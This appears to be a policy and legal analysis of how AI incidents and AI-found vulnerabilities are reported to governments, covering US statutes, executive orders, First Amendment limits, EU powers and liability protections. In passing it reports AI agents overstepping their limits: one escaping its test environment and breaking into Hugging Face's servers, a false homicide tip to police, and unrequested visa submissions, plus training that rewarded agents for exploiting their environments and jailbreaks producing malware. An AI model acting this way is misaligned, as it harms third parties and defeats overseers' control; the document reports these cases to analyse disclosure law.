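CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan defences with companies. The Collaborative's AI playbook, published in January 2025, explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. Gold Eagle, by contrast, mainly handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, though some companies may use both. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the new AI centre, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead.

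The clearest duplication is among the organisations that receive the reports. The Linux Foundation created Akrites, Chainguard created Athena, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, all within a few months of Gold Eagle. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, doubts that a separate clearinghouse was necessary and suggests giving existing structures more resources. Lorenc hopes that the programmes can work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". They need to agree on that order soon, or several coordinators could send the same volunteer the same report, which is the waste that Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent.

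### Who pays for the repairs?

Cybersecurity Dive reports that many open-source maintainers are volunteers and feel overwhelmed by AI-generated reports of flaws, some of them startlingly accurate.

The federal government has offered little help to the people who fix these flaws. The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources. Section 2(e) of the order directed officials to look for available grant money, but that money was for developing AI tools that detect flaws. Finding more flaws without more money to fix them would lengthen the backlog.

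AI companies have paid for some of this work. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups would come to less than $800 per flaw in its ledger. Its usage credits let maintainers run a model but don't pay anyone to check its output. A company that uses AI to find flaws could help more by sending a tested fix with each report and paying a maintainer to review it.

The EU plans to make companies that use open-source code in their products share the work of handling its flaws. From December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act is due to require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays developers to maintain important open-source software.

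Small utilities may have nobody to install a fix, even when it is free. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could be especially valuable to local governments and other small operators. Yet in September 2025 CISA stopped funding the main sharing centre for state and local governments, and the centre then began charging for membership. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026 to help find flaws and protect networks across state systems and critical infrastructure, but a small water company in a state without such a programme has to fund this work itself.

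In testimony to two House subcommittees in December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology urged Congress to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). Paying for staff at CISA, the CERT Coordination Center and small utilities would be a good start.

### When companies told the government first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, did not name the affected algorithms and kept their methods secret. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, encryption methods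 designed to resist quantum computers.

Telling a government first makes more sense for a flaw in an encryption algorithm than for one in ordinary software, because no single maintainer can release a fix. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to another, which can take years, and governments help set the standards. Some official networks got a head start on 2 December, when the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

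Because the findings were secret, everyone else had to guess how serious the problem was. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) says the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but a bank had no way to check this itself. The US government told Britain, and countries with weaker ties to the United States may have to wait longer for such warnings. The secrecy also may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately and another team could plausibly do the same before most users have switched.

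### Could governments keep flaws for their own use?

Governments have kept software flaws secret before. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool that exploited it. Hackers published the tool in April 2017, and the WannaCry attack used it the next month, disrupting British hospitals and many other organisations. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many users had not installed it.

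US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Its 2017 charter favours disclosure but lets agencies keep a flaw secret for intelligence, military or law-enforcement purposes. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it kept secret.

The NSA helps run this process and advises on Gold Eagle, so companies have some reason to worry about where their reports go. Neither the executive order nor the White House's launch statement rules out using the reports for spying. In China, rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry receiving these reports shared them with bodies linked to Chinese intelligence.

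The case for keeping flaws secret is probably weaker than it used to be. In 2017 researchers at the think tank RAND studied a private stockpile of flaws unknown to the public and estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7 per cent of them within a year. AI models have very likely raised that figure, so an agency that keeps a flaw secret now takes a greater risk that an attacker will find it too. As a simple safeguard, the White House could promise that no agency will use a flaw reported to Gold Eagle for spying or hacking, or delay its repair for that purpose, and let an independent inspector check that the promise is kept.

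## Do governments have the legal power to require this information?

Legislatures in the United States and Europe can require AI developers to report incidents and risks, and several have done so. A US president has much less power to do this alone, because an order to a private company usually needs a statute that authorizes it. The best available statute is the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used in 2023. Most of it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. US courts also limit what any government can make a company say, which is a bigger obstacle to requiring published risk assessments than to requiring confidential incident reports.

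### Statute, executive order and contract

| Source of power | Whom it binds | How it can end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every company within its scope | Repeal, a court ruling or, for a US state law, an overriding federal law | California's SB 53, the EU AI Act |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, and companies only where the president already has power over them | The president or a successor revokes it | Executive Order 14110 |
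| Contract | Companies that agree to it | It expires, or a party withdraws | Terms in a federal purchase |

The Supreme Court set the main limit on executive orders in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered the government to take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but can't create a new duty for AI companies by executive order alone.

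### How the Defense Production Act came to cover AI

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to keep the armed forces supplied during the Korean War, and has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not specify which part of the Defense Production Act its reporting rules relied on. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies section 705 as the main one. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime and can be fined up to $10,000.

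The Department of Commerce normally uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. In November 2026, for example, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America lists this survey under the Act. The AI rules were meant to work similarly, and Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) calls them a "DPA survey".

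Critics said this stretched the Act. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but says the information must help the government administer the Act or study the industrial base. The Act's purpose is to keep essential goods available, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra thinks the Biden administration mainly wanted the information to prepare future regulation. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance.

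The Institute for Law & AI considers the public arguments against the order legally dubious. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and a government that relies on AI for defence has good reason to ask who can build it and how well they protect it. The reporting rules were also narrower than Mehra suggests. They covered models that could pose serious security risks, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The aims Mehra cites, on discrimination, fraud and the labelling of AI content, come from the order's general statements of purpose.

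The legal case for Biden's order is weaker on duration, because the order required reports indefinitely, whereas Commerce's surveys usually describe an industry at one moment. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that an indefinite requirement was unusual, and notes that in 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected even to peacetime surveys under section 705.

No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so both sides are predicting what judges would do. The Act probably supports a one-off request for facts about frontier models, but it is less clear that it supports a permanent duty to report incidents. Even Mehra expects courts to defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

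It would be harder to use the Defense Production Act to make a company hand over a model. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that such a demand doesn't fit neatly into any part of the Act. They also doubt that courts would accept the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act as a basis for compulsory vetting. These are predictions too, and the one about the Defense Production Act draws partly on Mehra's reading.

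Title I of the Act goes further than section 705 by letting the president make companies accept government contracts and fulfil them before other work. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. According to Lawfare, Hegseth probably meant Title I, which would be a large escalation from Biden's request for information. Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI, but specific demands under the Act could still be unlawful.

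### Is the Act in force now?

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers were due to lapse on 11 December unless Congress renewed them again. An extension in late 2025 had carried them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill then set the December date, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill became law on 2 September. Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reports that Trump used the Act for that purpose in October.

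Section 705 is not on the Congressional Research Service's list of provisions exempt from the expiry date, so the government would lose its survey power if Congress did nothing. Congress let the Act lapse in 1990, and it was not in effect during the Gulf War.

The DPA Modernization Act would extend the powers to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but there was no matching Senate bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House bill would also limit the president's use of Title I's priority powers to declared emergencies or disasters, which would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out.

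### What can a task force enforce without a statute?

Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. The Force can't fine a company or issue a subpoena, but the agencies it coordinates have legal powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps lead the Force, can order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

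The president could also direct Commerce to turn the Force's demand for incident reports into a survey under section 705, which companies would be legally required to answer. The Trump administration would then be relying on much the same legal argument that supported the Biden rules it revoked, which may be one reason it has preferred to request information rather than require it.

Prosecutors can get information too. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. A grand jury can subpoena a company's records in such a case, but this helps only after officials suspect a crime.

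### When is a voluntary request hard to refuse?

A company has more reason to agree to a request if the government is also its customer. Federal agencies can write reporting duties into their contracts and cancel a contract if the company doesn't meet them. This power applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, but most leading American developers do.

Courts have stopped presidents from using contracts to regulate companies' wider conduct. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with labour law. The government could probably require a company to report incidents involving a model it has bought, since this protects the government as a buyer. A contract that required reports on all of a company's internal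 research would be easier to challenge.

Export controls may give the government even more leverage. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled software abroad or shows it to a foreign national inside the United States. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the department can impose this requirement by sending a letter to a particular company, without first issuing a public rule. Such a letter could be very costly for AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers and sell their models worldwide. Other developers saw this in June 2026, when a directive forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

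CAISI, which asks companies for voluntary access to their models, is part of the US Commerce Department, which also issues export licences. Companies may therefore consider their licences when CAISI asks for access, even if CAISI doesn't mention them. But export controls generally don't cover software that anyone can download, so they give officials little leverage over open models.

A company could challenge this kind of pressure in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials can't coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. A court would have to extend that ruling to cover pressure to hand over information. The company would also have to sue a government whose licences and contracts it needs, so the question may not reach a court soon.

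### How far can a law compel a company to speak?

Even a legislature has to respect the First Amendment, which protects the right of people and companies not to speak as well as their right to speak. Three cases set most of the limits on compulsory disclosure.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the advertisement to add that those clients might still owe court costs. A government can generally require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

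The Supreme Court narrowed this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The court ruled 5–4 that the law was probably unconstitutional because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. But the court said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings.

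*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the closest of the three to AI reporting. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, and the state published the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found this part of the law probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

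#### A confidential incident report

A requirement to file confidential incident reports should be fairly easy to defend. The reports mostly state facts about the company's own product, such as when an agent entered another organisation's server and what it did there, and the company doesn't have to tell its customers anything. Governments have long required similar reports on workplace injuries and faulty medical devices. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order for companies to file reports with a federal agency, although that case wasn't about free speech.

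A reporting requirement can still face strict scrutiny even if the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give opinions on what content might harm children, even though they would have given the assessments only to the state. An incident report requires much less opinion. The state laws' category on deception is the most open to challenge, because the company has to judge whether an episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

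#### A published risk assessment

A requirement to publish risk assessments is easier to challenge in court. Some of what developers must publish is factual, such as a model's release date or the extent to which outsiders tested it. But large developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which are judgements about the future that experts disagree on. A company could argue, as X did, that the state is making it take a position on a controversial subject.

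The states have a good answer, because these assessments concern the dangers of the company's own product. That makes them more like a safety warning than a report on how a platform treats other people's opinions. Each developer also sets its own risk thresholds and chooses its own words.

If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, preventing mass deaths would almost certainly count as a compelling interest. The states would have more trouble showing that their laws are narrowly tailored, because a company could argue that a confidential filing would protect the public just as well while compelling less speech. The states would need to show what publication adds, for example that outside researchers can find mistakes that officials miss.

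No court is known to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to the California, New York or Illinois reporting laws, so this is a prediction. *X Corp.* doesn't bind the federal appeals courts that cover New York and Illinois, so those courts could reach a different result. The leading developers may have little reason to sue, since most of them published similar documents before any law required them to.

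### Can the federal government override state laws?

Congress can override the state laws, but the president can't do so by order. Overriding state law, known as preemption, normally requires a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let President George W. Bush override Texas law with a memorandum.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore works indirectly. According to CSIS, it sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and could limit federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. That standard would survive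 a legal challenge only if courts agreed that Congress had given the commission power over AI models, which is doubtful. The funding limits have a similar weakness, because an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress allows.

The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury. A ruling in that case would not directly settle whether a state can require incident reports. The department could also argue that state AI laws burden commerce between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that affected farmers across the country (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*).

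Legislation would be much more effective, but Congress has not yet passed any of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws | Congress dropped it in July 2025 |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Would replace "cumbersome" existing and future state laws with a light national framework | Recommendations to Congress |
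| Bipartisan discussion draft, June 2026 | Would temporarily displace certain state laws | Not enacted |

The effect of any preemption clause on incident reporting would depend on its wording. A clause that covered all state rules on developing AI models would probably end the reporting duties in SB 53. Unless Congress also set a federal reporting duty, governments in the United States would then receive less information than they do now.

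#### California's clause on equivalent federal rules

SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, lets developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state has designated that rule as substantially equivalent or stricter. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the rule must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses this option declares it to the Office of Emergency Services and can later reverse the choice.

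The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to report to California, so the state could stop receiving some incident reports directly. The developer would still have to publish its safety framework and send the state its summaries of risks from internal use, because a different section of the law imposes those duties.

This arrangement differs from preemption because California decides whether the federal rule is good enough, and its Office of Emergency Services must withdraw the designation if the rule no longer meets the conditions. Under preemption, Congress could impose a weaker national standard without California's consent. A federal agency that wanted a single national reporting system could therefore start by writing a rule that California would accept, without waiting for Congress to resolve the preemption debate. The agency would still need a statute to make that rule compulsory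 for companies that didn't choose it.

### Why the European Commission has a clearer power

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model for the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

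The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these fines. It has held since *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission can require companies to hand over facts and documents, but not to admit to breaking the law. The court would probably apply a similar limit under the AI Act, though it has not yet had to decide.

Freedom of expression is also less of an obstacle in the EU. In 2016 the Court of Justice upheld rules requiring health warnings to cover 65 per cent of the front and back of cigarette packets (*Philip Morris Brands*). The Commission's main legal difficulty is the scope of the Act. If a court decided that the Act doesn't cover models that a company never releases, the Commission could not use Article 91 to investigate the escape of such a model.

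## Which laws protect or discourage voluntary sharing?

The main US law that protects voluntary sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers technical information about cyber threats but leaves out much of what a developer would report about a model that misbehaved on its own. It will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. State and EU reporting laws keep incident reports largely out of public view but let officials use them against the company that filed them. On 7 December the Trump administration told agencies to look for ways to reduce the legal risk of voluntary reporting, though the administration can't stop private lawsuits.

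### How can a candid report hurt the company that writes it?

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. In a US court, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it. Federal rules stop plaintiffs from citing a later repair as proof of negligence, but many courts don't extend this protection to the analysis behind the repair. Explaining a fault may therefore expose a company to more legal risk than fixing it.

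OpenAI admitted in its report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and this admission could help California in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Plaintiffs look for such admissions, although California had its own subpoena and may not need the report.

Companies often have lawyers direct an investigation so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings, but courts sometimes reject the claim. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its data breach, even though the firm had worked under the direction of the bank's lawyers. A company that expects such an order has a reason to put less in writing.

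Prosecution is probably a smaller risk. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. However, a report showing that staff knew an agent was inside another company's network and let it continue could provide some of that proof.

Reporting can also put trade secrets at risk, because the law protects them only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company may have a constitutional claim if the government reveals its trade secrets after promising confidentiality, but not if it made no such promise. Federal agencies can withhold confidential business information requested under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency has to decide that this exemption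 applies, and the requester can challenge the decision in court.

Sharing with rivals adds another risk, since antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act deals with most of these risks, but only for cybersecurity information. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and the federal government, even where other laws would prohibit it. An indicator is information needed to describe, for example, a software vulnerability, a way around a security control or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure could be a rule that blocks traffic from an attacker's server. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows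 is not directly related to the threat.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving this information in line with the Act. The company can still be sued over the failure it reports. If OpenAI told CISA how its agent had entered a server, the server's owner couldn't sue over that message but could still sue over the break-in.

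To get the legal protection, a company that sends information to the federal government electronically must usually use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. Follow-up messages and regulated companies' messages to their own regulators are exempt from this requirement. A developer that emailed CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, would probably not qualify for the protection.

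The antitrust exemption lets two or more companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent or investigate a threat. It doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the shared information from public-records requests, and sharing it doesn't waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. The U.S. Code also bars regulators from using the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though they can use it when writing new cybersecurity rules. Prosecutors can use it in cases of hacking, fraud, espionage or trade-secret theft, so the Act doesn't give companies immunity from criminal charges.

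The Act creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning, and agencies can't use it to demand information or to make sharing a condition of a federal contract.

### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Act is in force in early December 2026, after a year of lapses and short extensions:

- **30 September 2025:** The Act expires after ten years.
- **12 November 2025:** A spending law revives it until 30 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* notes that Congress changed only the expiry date.
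- **3 February 2026:** After a gap of a few days, another spending law extends it to 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.
- **2 September 2026:** Public Law 119-103 moves the date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Information that companies share before the 2015 Act lapses keeps its protection afterwards, but anything they share later does not.

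*Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (Defense One, 2026) describes broad support from officials and industry, but reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has routinely opposed extending the Act without changes.

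It is unclear how much the lapses have reduced sharing. During the first one, officials and executives told Cybersecurity Dive that the government might be receiving less information because companies feared the legal risks, but this was a concern rather than a measured decline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), says that short renewals also make it difficult for companies to plan.

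Legal protection doesn't guarantee much sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) reports that the government's automated programme for exchanging cyber threat indicators mainly distributes information from government agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the programme fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force.

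### What if a model misbehaves without an attack?

The Act's protections depend on its definition of a "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code (2024) defines this as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition doesn't mention a human attacker, so it probably covers an AI agent that breaks into a server, but probably not one that causes trouble without threatening a computer system's security.

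The table applies the definition to the 2026 incidents and some related cases. No court is known to have ruled on any of these questions.

| What a developer might share | Does the 2015 Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The flaw an agent used to enter Hugging Face's servers | Yes |
| How the agent got out of its test environment | Probably, because it describes a way round a security control |
| Why staff let the test continue after an alert | Probably not |
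| The false homicide tip to Philadelphia police | Probably not |
| The visa forms that a model submitted on a public website | Probably not |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write malware | Arguable |
| A model's ability to help design a biological weapon | No |

Even after a break-in, the Act would protect an incident report's technical details, which help others block the same attack, but probably not its account of the management decisions and training methods that explain why the attack happened.

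The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to widen the Act's definitions. Congress could add control incidents and near misses to the information the Act covers. If Congress extended the Act to 2035 without changes, these incidents could remain uncovered for another nine years.

### What can rival developers tell each other?

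The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director told a House subcommittee in June that all six had joined its agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, are not part of the agreement, and the 2015 Act gives them no right to receive what the members share.

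The Act's antitrust exemption covers some of this exchange. If Google told Microsoft about a flaw in software that both companies use to isolate agents, the exemption would almost certainly apply. It probably wouldn't apply if Google shared a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a pathogen, because the safeguard that the jailbreak bypasses protects people and not a computer system.

Sharing outside the exemption can still be legal. Since *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), courts have generally weighed the benefits of an information exchange against its harm to competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and unlike prices or business plans. The same reasoning should apply to most technical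 warnings about AI models.

Warnings about dangerous capabilities are the hardest case. Suppose Anthropic warned OpenAI that an unreleased model could disable a type of power-station equipment. OpenAI could help protect power stations, but it would also learn how advanced Anthropic's next model was. The Forum could reduce this problem by having its staff combine warnings and remove company names and release dates. An agreement between members to delay releases would carry much more antitrust risk than a warning, even if they made it for safety reasons.

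Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in favourable rules, but the request is modest, and officials could meet it without a new statute. Companies can already ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement.

### How confidential are the mandatory reports?

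Companies may write more candidly if they know who will read a report. California, New York and the EU all restrict public access to incident reports, but none guarantees that a report will be seen only by the office that receives it.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public request an incident report? | Exempt | Exempt | Officials can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires release |
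| Who else may receive it? | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any governmental entity | National authorities, and foreign ones that have agreed to keep it confidential |
| Can officials use it against the company? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's public-records exemption also covers whistleblowers' reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing on an incident report, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. This wording still lets them send a report containing trade secrets. Once a federal agency had the report, federal law would determine whether the public could see it.

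Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets more explicitly, by requiring authorities to safeguard them, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. But admitting a mistake is no safer in the EU, because the AI Office both receives the reports and brings enforcement cases.

A public-records exemption doesn't stop a plaintiff in an American lawsuit from asking a judge to make the company hand over its own copy of the information it shared. Companies mainly concerned about lawsuits therefore need separate protection in court.

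### What must Anthropic now tell investors?

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it has to follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules for listed companies. One rule requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days, but it covers only unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. The theft of Claude's weights would probably qualify, but a Claude model breaking into somebody else's server usually wouldn't.

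A company can delay this disclosure if the US attorney general finds that the disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Anthropic could therefore tell the government about a serious theft before telling investors, but it couldn't decide on the delay alone.

More general rules cover what Anthropic says about its models. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Listed companies don't have to announce every material fact immediately, but they can't mislead investors with half-truths. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, because its filings described privacy problems as a future risk when managers allegedly already knew of a serious flaw in Google+. Anthropic could face a similar claim if it warned investors that a model "could" escape a test without mentioning that one recently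 had.

A prospectus for a share offering carries more legal risk, because investors can sue the company over a material error or omission without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in October, the same month it disclosed the visa forms and the false police tip. Preparing to list may have encouraged these disclosures, though there is no direct evidence of this.

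Listing its shares could also make Anthropic more cautious about publishing minor incidents, since an announcement that lowers the share price can lead to a lawsuit. Confidential reports to government carry less of this risk. The rule against giving selected people information before the public applies to disclosures to investors and market professionals, not to safety reports sent to officials. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so it has fewer duties to disclose, but securities fraud law still applies when it sells shares privately.

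### The administration's change of approach

In October 2026 the administration was relying on the threat of legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure the same month.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 12 November task force members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. EconoTimes stresses that the members only discussed possible approaches and did not create a rule or a new legal protection.

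Emergent went further, reporting that officials urged agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for 12 months because older enforcement standards might discourage sharing. Emergent is a software company and gave the wrong date for the meeting, so its account is weak evidence on its own. But a White House memo dated 7 December broadly supports the account and uses the same 12-month period.

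President Donald Trump's memo tells agencies to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). Agencies are supposed to propose ways to ease liability, but companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

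The memo doesn't itself create a safe harbour for companies that report. Each agency would first have to change its own policy, and it could waive only the penalties that the law allows it to. The president also can't use a memo to block a customer's lawsuit or California's case against OpenAI. The 2015 Act doesn't cover a model that misbehaves without creating a cyber threat, and it's unclear whether the new policies will.

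### Do safe harbours shelter negligence?

The best argument for safe harbours is that a government gives up little by waiving a penalty for something it would never have discovered, and it gets an early warning that it can pass to other companies. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for this reason.

The main objection to legal protection for companies that share information is that a careless company could ignore warnings, let an AI agent break into a hospital's network and then avoid the consequences by filing a report. The hospital could lose its right to compensation, and other companies would have less reason to prevent similar accidents. This is a strong argument against broad immunity, but most existing schemes offer much narrower protection.

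| Scheme | What the company or person gains | What the scheme doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | No lawsuit over the sharing itself, and limits on regulators' use of the information | The underlying failure; criminal conduct |
| CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents | Nobody can demand the report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence | The same facts, if someone obtains them elsewhere |
| EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Notifying the authorities doesn't in itself increase liability | Any liability that already existed |
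| NASA's aviation reporting system | No fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation reported within 10 days | Crimes, accidents and recent repeat violations |
| US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy | A reduced fine for disclosing a violation within 21 days and correcting it promptly | Serious harm, repeat violations and money saved by breaking the rules |

CIRCIA's approach would best address the fear of lawsuits. A hospital that sued the developer could still use server logs and witnesses to show what an agent did, but it couldn't use the developer's report. Extending this protection to AI control incidents would require an act of Congress.

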